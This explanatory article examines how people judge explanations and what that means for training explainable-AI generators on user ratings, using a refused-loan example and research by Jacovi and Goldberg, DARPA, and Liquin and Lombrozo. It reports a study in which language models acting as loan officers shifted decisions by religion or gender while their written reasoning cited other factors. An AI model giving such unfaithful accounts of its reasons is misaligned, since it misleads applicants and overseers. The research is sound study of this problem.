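# Psychological theories of explanation and the training of explainable AI on user ratings

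## What it means for an AI system to explain itself

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is AI research that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system does. Early AI systems reasoned over symbols that a person could more or less read, so a record of the steps could serve as an explanation. Machine learning made the problem harder. A neural network computes with a very large set of numbers learned in training, and a person cannot simply read a reason off them. Someone has to produce the explanation by other means, and someone then has to judge whether it is good.

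Psychologists study why some explanations satisfy people and others do not, and how closely that satisfaction matches what people have learned. Developers of explainable AI (XAI) drew on this work, and they also ask users to rate explanations. Some then use the ratings, or a model that predicts them, to train the system that writes the explanations. This training might produce accurate explanations, or it might produce ones that users merely like. Telling these apart requires a few distinctions that the everyday phrase "a good explanation" does not make, and the example of a refused loan illustrates them.

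### One refusal, two explanations

A woman asks a bank for a loan. An AI system scores her application and refuses it, and the bank has to tell her why. To keep the case simple, suppose that the system awards points for three things, adds them up and approves anyone who reaches 74. She gets 8 points for the time she has lived at her present address, 17 for her existing debts and 21 for her income, which makes 46. The bank could send her this letter, the address explanation:

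> The main factor was the short time you have lived at your current address. Your existing debts also counted against you, though probably less. How we rank the two depends on which other applicants we compare you with.

Or it could send the income explanation:

> Your income is too low for a loan of this size. People on lower incomes fall behind with repayments more often, and we do not want to put you in that position.

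The income explanation is easier to understand, since it gives one cause with a consequence that anyone can follow. But it is wrong, because her income did not contribute to the rejection of her application.

US credit rules offer a way to check. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on refusal letters, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable methods for picking out the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who reached the pass mark or came in slightly above it. Or it can make the same comparison with the average of all applicants. With some invented averages, the woman's case comes out like this:

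| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 8 | 30 | 22 | 14 | 6 |
| Existing debts | 17 | 25 | 8 | 27 | 10 |
| Income | 21 | 20 | none | 19 | none |

Her address is the main reason when she is compared with people who just passed, but her debts are when she is compared with everybody. So even in a system that a clerk could check by hand, there is some latitude in choosing the "main" reason, and the hedges in the address explanation reflect this. Neither method lists income as a reason, so that latitude doesn't extend to income.

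### Truth about the world and faithfulness to the system

The income explanation contains the claim that low income predicts default and implies that income drove this refusal. Repayment records can settle the first claim, which may well be true, but only the workings of the system can settle the second. The explanation can therefore be right about borrowers even if income did not drive the refusal.

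An explanation can also describe a system's decision accurately and still be a poor guide to the world. Suppose a lender's system marks people down for driving an old car, although a car's age has nothing to do with whether its owner repays. An applicant refused for this reason still needs to hear it, because it gives her something to contest, and a more sensible-sounding reason would hide the fault. The CFPB requires lenders to disclose the actual reason, even where its link to creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. A lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, but it need not describe how or why the factor counted against her.

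Researchers call this second kind of accuracy faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the system's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) pointed out that any explanation a person can take in is an approximation and so loses information. If one counterexample were enough to reject a method, every method would fail. They asked instead for graded standards that would let researchers call a method faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

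Checking faithfulness means looking at a table for the points system, but running an experiment for a language model. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers, using a set of 2,500 synthetic applications. To test whether an attribute mattered, they had another model write two versions of an application, one that brought the attribute out and one that removed or reversed it, and collected a decision on each. A single changed decision could be chance, but if the attribute has no influence, changes should fall about equally in both directions. A significant imbalance over many pairs is therefore evidence of influence. They counted an influence as unstated if the written reasoning of the model making the decision cited the attribute as a justification in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

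In one of their pairs, which is close to the woman's case, two applications had identical finances and differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, refused one and approved the other. In its written reasoning, the model treated the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern when it refused, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved. Over the full set, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasoning for only 12.4% of the changed decisions. Five of the seven models favored women without citing gender as a reason.

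These effects are small, and a rewritten application can differ in more than the intended attribute. Arcuschin and colleagues screened for that problem and excluded 42% of the candidate attributes because of it, but they do not think the screen caught everything. The religion case does clearly show how little a reader can tell from one letter. Each piece of reasoning is sensible by itself, and the problem appears only when the two are compared, which an applicant cannot do because they never see the other one.

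### What a reader can judge

The explanation generator is the part of an AI system, or a separate model, that produces the explanation a user sees. In the points system, it could be a few lines of code that compute the shortfalls and fill in a form letter, or a language model trained on thousands of letters written by people. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about the second design. A generator trained on human-written explanations learns what such explanations look like, but nothing in its training ties its text to the computation behind the decision. It could produce the income explanation for the woman simply because letters about refused loans often mention income.

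A generator of this sort can be expected to produce plausible explanations, meaning ones that seem convincing to a reader, whether or not they are faithful. The two properties vary independently. The income explanation is plausible but unfaithful, while a printout of every number in a neural network would be faithful in a sense but convince nobody. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. They gave the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning.

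Jacovi and Goldberg argued that one cannot find out whether an explanation is faithful by asking people. People who already understand the model well enough to check the explanation do not need it, and people who do need it have nothing to check it against. Their judgments therefore measure plausibility. For anyone who collects ratings, this is their paper's most important claim, and it is hard to dispute in the case of an applicant who has only a single letter. It applies less strictly to someone who can feed the system altered applications and observe the results, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, but that person relies more on an experiment than on an impression of the text.

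Jacovi and Goldberg were nearly as wary of judging explanations by how well people perform with them. They imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions as a result, but the highlights would still not explain how the system reached any answer.

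Persuasiveness is an explanation's power to make people accept a conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is right. Many researchers use the word interchangeably with plausibility, but the loan example shows why it helps to keep them apart. The woman might find the income explanation believable as an account of what the bank's system did and still think the refusal unjust. The letter would be persuasive as well as plausible only if it also convinced her that the bank was right to turn her down. In a second paper from the same year, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argued that the recipient of an explanation wants to understand how a decision came about, not to be persuaded that it is correct, even when it is. If a system is designed to give plausible explanations, its goal differs from the recipient's, and they treat this as an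 ethical issue.

In this setting, understanding a system means having a good mental model of how it behaves. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) describes a mental model as something a person builds from prior experience, and a common way to test it is to ask the person to predict what the system will do. Suppose the bank gives the woman the income explanation, then asks what would happen if she applied again with a higher salary and the same new address. She would expect approval, but if a higher income can add only a few points to her score, she would be refused again. After the address explanation, she would probably predict the result correctly, and would know to wait or to pay down her debts.

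### DARPA's program and its measures

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, gave the young field much of its vocabulary. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (August 10, 2016), DARPA intended explanations for an "end user" who depends on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue. DARPA wanted such users to understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively.

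The call set three problems: how to build models that are easier to explain, how to design the interface that presents the explanation, and how to work out what people need psychologically from an explanation. For the third, it cited two works by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, one on the structure and function of explanations and one on their role in reasoning. The next day, the program's manager, David Gunning (2016), presented "Psychology Theories of Explanation" as material for the program to summarize, apply and turn into a computational theory. His slides, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed five classes of measure for how effective an explanation is.

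| Class of measure | What Gunning listed | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Clarity and utility of the explanation, both as user ratings | Does the applicant find the letter clear and useful? |
| Mental model | Understanding of single decisions and of the whole model, its strengths and weaknesses, and predictions of what it will do | Can she predict the result of a new application? |
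| Task performance | Whether the explanation improves the user's decisions | Does a loan officer who reads it catch more mistaken refusals? |
| Trust assessment | Appropriate future use and trust | Does the officer overrule the system when it is wrong, and only then? |
| Correctability ("extra credit") | Identifying and correcting errors, continuous training | Can the officer find a faulty factor and get rid of it? |

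The table has no row for faithfulness. The mental-model tests come closest to measuring it, because a person who has learned the wrong reason will tend to predict the wrong decisions, and the satisfaction ratings are the furthest from it. In 2019, Gunning and Aha restated the measures in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* and defined satisfaction as the user's subjective rating of an explanation's completeness, usefulness and accuracy, as well as of satisfaction itself. But the woman with the income explanation cannot check whether it accurately describes why she was refused, so she can only rate how accurate it seems.

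In this scheme, clarity ratings are used to evaluate explanations that a system has already produced. Training on the ratings, which means adjusting the generator to raise them, is a further step that Gunning does not list. In its call, DARPA also asked for a computational model that would predict how effective an explanation would be, and for fully automated checks that developers could run "immediately and often." It wanted these for design and evaluation, but a program that predicts people's reactions can also serve as a training target, as reward models trained on human judgments now do.

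The program ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, handled the psychology. According to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, the subgroup that worked on psychological models consisted of Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and Clancey himself. The team reviewed the literature, collected cases of people explaining complex systems to one another, and advised the developers on how to test their work. By 2019 it had diagrammed a model of the process. In this model, an explanation may satisfy the user at first, and it revises the user's mental model. A better mental model improves performance and leads to appropriate trust. Satisfaction was one of several stages, each with its own test. The Naval Research Laboratory, the independent evaluator, had the teams compare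 users who got full explanations with users who got partial ones or none, and with users of an ordinary system that could not explain itself.

Gunning and Aha concluded that automatic scoring of explanations would be convenient but could not replace experiments with people. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA presentation from July 2021, Matt Turek counted 12,700 participants in those experiments. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved users' performance only if the task was difficult enough, and the effort of interpreting them could hold users back. Turek also warned that measures can change over time, so a favorable rating from a first encounter may not last.

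The program also had a clear success with mental models. One development team measured how well people did a task alone, then with an AI, then with the AI and its explanations. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports that participants began with "impressively wrong" ideas about the AI. Explanations improved both their mental models and their joint performance with it, and the team found no evidence of significant improvement without them. This is good evidence that explanations can teach people something true about a system, though it comes from one task, which the researchers designed so that the AI would help in some situations and not in others.

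The field as a whole made less use of these harder tests. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), many studies never tested their explanations on users, and many others relied heavily on users' self-reported satisfaction, trust and confidence. Researchers have also not settled how to measure faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, calls this an open problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process and the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

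Ratings are easier to collect than the other measures, since a developer can get them from anyone who has just read an explanation. When ratings are one measure among five, a misleading rating does limited harm, because a test of the user's predictions may expose it. A generator trained on ratings alone has no such check. The woman who received the income explanation might well give it top marks for clarity, and the generator would then become more likely to write a similar letter to the next applicant.

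## Why a good explanation feels satisfying

If the woman gives the income explanation top marks, she is reporting what psychologists call explanatory satisfaction, the positive feeling that an explanation has answered one's question. Psychologists measure it by asking people for a rating. How much the bank can learn from her rating depends partly on what the feeling is for. If people feel satisfied because they have learned something, her rating is some evidence that the letter taught her something. But if satisfaction merely encourages people to keep asking questions, the bank can conclude very little from her rating.

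### Gopnik's reward and Trout's objection

In the late 1990s, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed that people have a drive to find causes, much as they have a sexual drive. On this view, children and scientists share a mental system that builds theories about what causes what. The system needs evidence, which takes effort to get, because children have to play with things and scientists have to run experiments. The drive motivates this effort, and the feeling of having explained something rewards it. Gopnik compared this feeling to orgasm, which rewards behavior that leads to reproduction.

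The theory depends on the broad claim in *The Scientist as Child* that all children develop theories and usually arrive at the same ones at about the same age, although Gopnik granted that young children do not talk about forming theories. Even if that is right, it gives little reason to trust the feeling of satisfaction on any one occasion. Gopnik described the link between the feeling and the system that forms theories as contingent, as it is with sex. The pleasure only has to lead to the useful result often enough. People often enjoy sex that produces no children, and by the same reasoning they could enjoy an explanation that gets the causes wrong.

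The philosopher J. D. Trout thought the feeling was harmful. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), he described the "sense of understanding" as a kind of confidence that one has found the causes, due partly to hindsight. His examples of satisfying but false theories include Galen's diagnosis of melancholy from black bile and Ptolemy's earth-centered universe. Darwin had the same feeling about a correct theory when he called natural selection "so satisfactory" an explanation. People can also learn without the feeling. In one line of experiments, listeners heard words in several voices over several days. Afterwards they recognized words faster in those voices than in new ones, although they thought they had only been learning the words.

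As evidence of overconfidence, Trout used a 1977 study in which people answered questions about common causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they put the odds at 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time. As evidence of hindsight bias, he used a study in which people estimated the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union. When they tried to recall their estimates three to six months later, 84% of them remembered having expected what happened more than they really had. Anyone who receives an explanation is in a similar position. The woman already knows that the bank refused her, and a low income can make the refusal look inevitable.

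Trout suspected that the feeling also signals people to stop looking. If the woman feels she understands the refusal, she may never ask what else counted against her.

This is a good argument against treating satisfaction as proof, but a weaker one for calling it worthless. Trout chose the historical cases to make a point, and in his own figures the people who were surer were also right more often, so the feeling can carry some information even when it is badly inflated. In *Discussion note*, the philosopher de Regt (2004) replied that understanding matters to knowledge and defended a pragmatic conception of understanding. *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, a response to de Regt, rejects de Regt's reading of Trout as a fundamental misinterpretation. Part of the difficulty is that "understanding" can mean either a feeling or an ability, and a rating scale captures only the feeling.

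### Aligned and brute motivation

In *Motivated to learn*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) reported five studies that measured how satisfied people were with particular explanations and how much they learned from them. Neither Gopnik's theory nor Trout's argument included such measurements. Tania Lombrozo is the psychologist whose work DARPA cited in its call. She and Liquin compared two accounts of what satisfaction does.

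According to the aligned motivation account, people are more satisfied by explanations that teach them something new and useful about what they asked. According to the brute motivation account, satisfaction makes people want more explanations, but which ones they find satisfying has nothing to do with how much they learn. Liquin and Lombrozo compared these two possibilities to appetite. People might crave the most nutritious foods, or they might crave foods more or less regardless of nutrition and stay alive because craving makes them eat.

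They drew three predictions from the aligned account:

- **Actual learning:** people should be more satisfied the more they have learned, as measured by a test.
- **Perceived learning:** people should be more satisfied the more they believe they have learned.
- **Selective reinforcement:** a satisfying explanation should leave people less curious about the question it answered, more curious about related questions, and no more curious about unrelated ones.

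On the brute account, satisfaction should still encourage people to inquire further, but it should not be connected to either kind of learning.

Liquin and Lombrozo had doubts about the first prediction from the start. Earlier researchers had found that people often misjudge how well they understood a passage, partly because they rely on cues such as how easy it was to read. It would be odd if satisfaction were a better guide to learning than people's direct judgments of how much they learned.

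### Satisfaction follows perceived learning

In Study 1, 184 American adults each read four of 20 questions and answers from a children's reference book. One question was why some stars explode. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how satisfying each answer was, how much it had taught them and how useful it would be, along with several explanatory virtues (properties that people value in an explanation). In Study 2, 396 participants each read one of 20 somewhat harder explanations from introductory textbooks.

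The table gives standardized coefficients (β) for five of these judgments. A β of 0.30 means that people who rated an explanation one standard deviation higher on that judgment tended to be 0.30 standard deviations more satisfied, other things being equal.

| Judgment about the explanation | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It taught me something new | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| There is something to be learned from it | 0.31 | 0.07 (not significant) |
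| It will be useful to me | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| It reveals a genuine pattern | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Answering it took special expertise | 0.09 | 0.02 (not significant) |

The feeling of having learned something new and the expectation of using it predicted satisfaction in both studies, even after Liquin and Lombrozo allowed for people's interest in the topic and their prior knowledge. The exact division among the rows matters less because the judgments overlap. Some of the association in Study 2 may come from people who rate everything highly, since each participant rated only one explanation. This is less of a concern in Study 1, where each person rated four and the analysis allowed for generous raters.

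In Study 1, people who found an answer more satisfying were also more curious about follow-up questions on the same subject (β = 0.22). Study 2 added questions about other subjects. People who were more satisfied were again more curious about related questions (β = 0.32), as expected, but they were also more curious about unrelated ones (β = 0.17). Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that a reader who likes one answer may also expect good answers on other subjects from the same source.

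Their remaining prediction, that satisfied people would lose interest in the original question, failed. Curiosity about it fell after people read the answer, but no further for those who were more satisfied. This counts somewhat against Trout's idea that the feeling makes people stop looking. The evidence is indirect, because participants only rated their curiosity and nobody observed whether they would look for a rival explanation. The researchers also did not establish that satisfaction causes curiosity, since believing that one has learned something could produce both.

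### Satisfaction and tested learning

In Study 2, each participant also answered four multiple-choice questions after reading and rating an explanation. Two were about the substance of the explanation and two were about irrelevant details, such as the order of the information. In Study 3, 320 people each rated four of the textbook explanations and did some arithmetic as a distraction. They then wrote down two of the explanations from memory, as if explaining them to someone else, and took the same multiple-choice test.

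To score the written answers, Liquin and Lombrozo used a program that turns each word into a list of numbers based on how people use it. They averaged the numbers over each text and computed how similar the recalled explanation was to the original. To check the scores, a person who did not know them rated 100 of the recalled explanations on similarity to the original and on how much understanding they showed. Both ratings agreed moderately well with the program's scores.

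Here is how closely satisfaction followed the test results, including those from Study 4, which used some deliberately bad explanations. Where the 95% interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no association.

| Study | Test | Explanations | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Multiple choice | Textbook | −0.04 | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| 3 | Multiple choice | Textbook | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.13 |
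| 3 | Recall | Textbook | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| 4 | Recall | Good | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| 4 | Recall | Bad | −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.05 |

Even the largest of these is small. People whose recall was one standard deviation better were only about an eighth of a standard deviation more satisfied. In Study 3, people who remembered nothing about an explanation had rated it, on average, only 0.56 points lower on the seven-point scale than people who remembered something.

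The multiple-choice test was probably too crude to detect much. It had only four questions, and participants in Study 2 answered 60% correctly, while people in a pilot test who had not read the explanations scored up to 50%. The researchers also did not test participants beforehand, so some may have already known the answers. The recall result in Study 3 is more convincing because people who recalled one explanation well were more satisfied with that explanation but not with the other. If people with good memories were simply easier to please, they would have been more satisfied with both.

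In Study 2, perceived learning was no better than satisfaction as a measure of actual learning. People's ratings of how much they had learned were unrelated to their multiple-choice scores. The most likely reason satisfaction tracks learning so poorly is therefore that people do not know how much they have learned.

### Adding irrelevant detail

The textbook explanations were all reasonably good, so for Study 4 Liquin and Lombrozo took some bad ones from earlier work by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor on "reductive" information, meaning information about the smaller parts that make up the thing being explained. A reductive explanation of a psychological effect might mention a brain region, for example. Experts had confirmed that the reductive details in these materials added nothing to the explanations. Similarly, if the bank used a neural network, its letter could add that the network has twelve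 layers. This could be true and still not help the woman see why the bank refused her.

The 525 participants read explanations of findings in psychology and physics. Some gave a relevant reason and others did not, for instance because they were circular. Both kinds appeared with and without reductive detail. The participants rated their satisfaction and how much they had learned about the finding, and later tried to recall three of the explanations. The effects below are in standard deviations.

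| Change to the explanation | Satisfaction | Perceived learning | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relevant reason instead of a bad explanation | +0.46 | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Irrelevant reductive detail added | +0.10 | +0.17 | −0.08 (not significant) |

Irrelevant detail made people more satisfied and made them think they had learned more, but it did not improve their recall. In a further analysis, the recall data were about 28 times more likely if the detail had no effect than if it had one. Satisfaction itself is therefore also unlikely to improve memory, for example by making people pay more attention to explanations they like, because the irrelevant detail should then have improved recall too.

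The first row of the table is more encouraging for anyone who collects ratings. Participants noticed when an explanation failed to explain, and this lowered their satisfaction over four times as much as removing the irrelevant detail did. Ratings can therefore help weed out empty explanations, at least when readers can tell from the text that they are empty. The income explanation doesn't have this flaw because it gives a good reason, although the bank's actual reason was different.

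Liquin and Lombrozo then asked whether perceived learning could account for these effects on satisfaction. Statistically, perceived learning about the finding in question accounted for all of the effect of irrelevant detail, but only part of the effect of a relevant reason. A general sense of having learned something played no additional role. They suggest that people like irrelevant detail because they mistake it for an answer to their question.

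They also suggest a more charitable reading, in which a person who hears that an ability depends on a certain brain region has not learned how it works but does have somewhere to look. Other psychologists had found a similar effect with labels. People preferred the explanation that Randy copies others because of "Depathapy," a made-up condition defined as the tendency to copy others, to one that cited only the tendency, largely because they took the name to refer to some known cause. In *Tautological formal explanations*, people in Russia and Chile found tautologies that used a label more satisfying than plain ones, but less satisfying than proper explanations.

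Other researchers have partly confirmed the effect of irrelevant neuroscience. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* also includes an online study, in which people with less expertise rated bad explanations higher if they contained superfluous neuroscience, whereas experts rated them lower. In the classroom, where students rated only one item, they clearly preferred a good explanation without the neuroscience, but this became apparent only after about 400 of them had taken part. The allure is probably real for novices, who include nearly all loan applicants when the subject is the bank's system, but it is small enough that a modest study could easily miss it or find the opposite.

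### Changing satisfaction without changing the explanation

The earlier studies could not establish that perceived learning causes satisfaction. In Study 5, Liquin and Lombrozo therefore used a fake test to change how much people thought they had learned without changing the explanations. About half of the 204 participants took an "assessment" that supposedly identified the kinds of explanation they learned from best. They then read ten explanations from the children's reference book, five randomly labeled as high in learning for them and five as low.

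Participants believed they had learned more from the explanations with the high label, by 0.22 standard deviations, and were more satisfied with them, by 0.24. The labels had no effect on a control question about whether the explanation reminded participants of a film or TV show, so the labels had not just raised ratings on every question.

The other half took a fake assessment of which explanations they would find satisfying. The high label raised satisfaction by 0.33 standard deviations and perceived learning by 0.29, so the causation seems to run in both directions. The second result is a little less clear because this time the label also raised answers to the control question, by 0.11. In both groups, the labels had more effect on people who thought the assessment had predicted their reactions well. This is consistent with the labels changing how people felt, but some participants may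 also have guessed which ratings the researchers expected.

The two-way result weakens the interpretation of Study 4. The conclusion that irrelevant detail satisfies people by making them feel they have learned assumes that satisfaction does not itself produce that feeling. Study 5 is evidence that it does, so the detail might please people first, and their satisfaction might then make them feel they have learned something. Liquin and Lombrozo dismissed the equivalent analysis in Study 5 as invalid for this reason, and had already called the one in Study 4 tentative.

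A rating can rise without any change to the explanation. If the bank told the woman that applicants like her learn a lot from this kind of letter, she might rate both the income explanation and the address explanation somewhat higher.

### Imperfect alignment

Liquin and Lombrozo concluded that satisfaction is "imperfectly aligned" with learning. Satisfaction leads people toward explanations they believe they are learning from, which helps them learn only to the extent that this belief is accurate. In Study 4, perceived learning and satisfaction were each associated with better recall for good explanations but not for bad ones.

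They think some misalignment might be useful. Someone who pursued only what taught her the most right now might never take up a subject, such as a science, whose benefits take a long time to appear. They admit this is speculation, and they also see dangers. People with an illusion of explanatory depth, who think they understand something better than they do, may not bother to ask about it. In an echo chamber, falsehoods can also feel like discoveries.

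If participants do not distinguish satisfaction from perceived learning, the strong link between them means little, and the conclusion is weaker. Liquin and Lombrozo think this somewhat unlikely, because the two ratings were far from perfectly correlated, but they acknowledge that their experiment may not have separated the two well. Study 4 offers some support for the distinction, since a relevant reason raised satisfaction by more than perceived learning could explain.

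The weak link between satisfaction and actual learning is also open to doubt, because the tests measured what people remembered several minutes after reading, while the aligned account is about what they learn as they read. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest a better test would have people use an explanation to make predictions or draw new conclusions, which is close to how XAI researchers test mental models.

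Later studies that tested understanding or performance have had mixed results. In *Crowd-counting technology within the Smart City context*, people who read what a crowd-counting system was for felt they understood it better than people who read how it worked, and they also did better on an objective measure. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), by contrast, people found empty explanations from an AI system about as satisfying as useful ones, but those who got the useful ones scored higher on puzzles afterwards.

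Satisfaction can track success closely when people can sense whether they have succeeded. In *Reliable retrieval is intrinsically rewarding*, people learned pairs of words and rated their satisfaction each time they tried to recall a word. Their ratings averaged 0.67 when they were right and 0.39 when they gave a wrong answer. They were also much more confident when they were right, so they evidently had some sense of whether they had found the word. A person reading an explanation of something unfamiliar may have no comparable sense of success.

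None of the five studies tested how satisfied people are with false explanations. The bad explanations in Study 4 were uninformative, and the good ones came from published research materials. Liquin and Lombrozo point out that a person can remember a completely false explanation very well, and that this would not normally count as useful learning. The woman might repeat the income explanation word for word and get an excellent recall score, but still be wrong about why the bank refused her.

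## Features that make people prefer one explanation to another

The income explanation gives one cause, while the address explanation gives two. It also includes how that cause leads to harm (people on lower incomes fall behind with repayments) and the purpose of the refusal (to spare the woman that harm). Many people like these features in an explanation, but an explanation can have them whether or not it matches how the bank's system scored her.

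Philosophers who defend "inference to the best explanation" think such features can be a guide to truth. They say that when several explanations fit the facts, we should choose the one that would explain them best. Favoring explanations with a given feature helps us find the truth only if they are true more often than explanations without it.

### Simplicity

Ockham's razor is the advice not to assume more causes than one needs. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) tested whether people follow it, using invented diseases so that nobody could draw on medical knowledge. Students read about an alien with sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, a second causes only the sore minttels, and a third causes only the purple spots. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% of the students chose the single disease. Many reasoned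 that an alien was more likely to have one disease than two, which is sensible if the diseases are similarly rare.

But suppose that 5% of patients have the disease that causes both symptoms, and 30% have each of the other two. If the three diseases occur independently, 9% of patients (30% × 30%) have the pair. Each disease always produces its symptoms, so the symptoms are equally likely under either explanation, and only the base rates matter. About 13.6% of patients have both symptoms (5% plus 9%, minus the 0.45% who have all three diseases and would otherwise be counted twice). The simpler explanation is less probable, since 37% of these patients have the single disease and 66% have the pair, with a small overlap.

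Lombrozo gave 144 students problems of this kind, with base rates that varied from student to student. In another experiment, 108 students watched test results for individual aliens instead of reading the base rates. The table shows how many students chose the single disease, and how many would have chosen it if their choices had been split in proportion to the odds.

| Odds of one disease against two | In proportion to the odds | Students who read the base rates | Students who saw individual cases |
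|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 2 to 3 | 40% | 61% | not tested |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

The odds of the 5% disease against the pair are 5 to 9. This falls between the third and fourth rows, where most students who read the base rates chose the less probable explanation. In that experiment, students' choices shifted with the odds about as much as they should have, but from a starting point that favored the single disease by a factor of about 4 (95% interval 2.3 to 6). Lombrozo concluded that people give simpler explanations a higher prior probability, which is the probability they assign before considering the evidence. Her benchmark is also lenient, because someone who always picked the more probable explanation would never choose the single disease in the bottom four rows.

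Much of the preference for a single cause seems to come from not multiplying the probabilities of the separate causes. At odds of 2 to 3, Lombrozo told one group that 50 aliens had the single disease and 73 had both of the other diseases. Only 17% then chose the single disease. Asking a different group for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one had less effect, with 46% still choosing the single disease. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* reports consistent results from seven later experiments with 2,820 participants. People preferred simple causes when they had no statistics, but having statistics often shrank and reversed the preference.

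Choosing a simple explanation may also distort people's memory of the evidence. At odds of 1 to 2, students who had watched the test results and chosen the single disease later estimated that 19% of aliens had it. Those who had chosen the pair of diseases estimated 8%, and the true figure was 7%. Lombrozo thinks the choice caused the overestimate, because the two groups gave similar estimates when the odds were better for the single disease.

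### Absent causes

An explanation that gives one cause usually implies that the other possible causes are absent. If the bank tells the woman only that her income is too low, she will probably assume that her debts are fine. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo proposed that people prefer simple explanations partly because they ignore these implied absences.

Let A be a cause that produces two effects, and let B and C each produce one of them. All three are equally common and occur independently. Whether absences matter then depends on how common the causes are:

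| How often each cause is present | Ignoring absences: A, against B and C | Counting absences: A alone, against B and C without A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of cases | 20% against 4% | 12.8% against 3.2% |
| 80% of cases | 80% against 64% | 3.2% against 12.8% |

When causes are rare, the single cause is more probable whether or not absences are counted. When causes are common, two of them are seldom both absent, so A alone becomes the less probable explanation. In the example of the 5% disease, counting absences widens the gap, since 2.5% of patients have only the single disease and 8.6% have only the pair.

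Vrantsidis and Lombrozo asked people to compare explanations for why museum clocks ran slow and skipped hours. The explanations included which causes were absent, so one was misplaced spring-plugs but not worn gears or a winding malfunction. On a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers favor the single cause, the average answer was 1.84 when the causes were rare. It should have reversed to about −1.84 when they were common, but it fell only to 1.13. Among the participants whose answers allowed a comparison, 43% favored the single cause whether the causes were rare or common, and 14% correctly switched away from it when they were common.

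People did better when the absences affected the result. In one scenario, Machine A takes four ounces of oil, Machines B and C take two each, and exactly four ounces are missing from the store-room. People who think this through must consider which machines were not refilled, because refilling all three would have used eight ounces. In scenarios like this, 34% of people switched correctly, compared with 16% when the absences made no difference.

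In the last study, a machine that was not in high-power mode was in low-power mode, which also used some power, so there was no longer an absence to overlook. The average preference now flipped almost symmetrically, from 2.19 to −1.89. This is good evidence that overlooked absences contribute to the bias, but it does not isolate their effect, because both explanations now described the state of three machines and so neither was simpler. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo accept that people may also prefer simple explanations because they are easier to process.

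A more recent preprint, *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, supports that second possibility. The bias toward the simpler explanation disappeared when the researchers described the two-cause explanation more accessibly, or when participants had seen several similar scenarios, although the number of causes stayed the same. Mathematical errors biased participants' estimates of prior probability toward the complex explanation, which conflicts with Lombrozo's earlier conclusion that people prefer simpler explanations because they assign them a higher prior probability. If the preprint's findings hold up, her factor of 4 partly reflects how hard the two-disease option was to think about.

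*Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations*, which had 766 participants, found that people relied on simplicity more when they aimed to be accurate than when they aimed to be efficient, and that those who used it made slower but more accurate judgments. The preference for simple explanations therefore should not be put down to laziness. In many everyday cases one cause is more likely than two, and complex theories can fit chance patterns in the data and then predict new cases badly.

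*The Allure of Simplicity* found that merely labeling an explanation "simplest" could bias people's choices beyond what the probabilities justified. People resisted the label better when the subject was familiar and less mathematical. A bank's scoring system is unfamiliar and mathematical to most applicants, so the label may sway them more easily.

### When people want more causes

In a study of real-world explanations, psychologists asked 235 people to rate 24 answers from a Reddit forum where people explain difficult subjects in plain terms. Answers with more separate causes tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.64), and so did answers that readers considered more complex (0.49).

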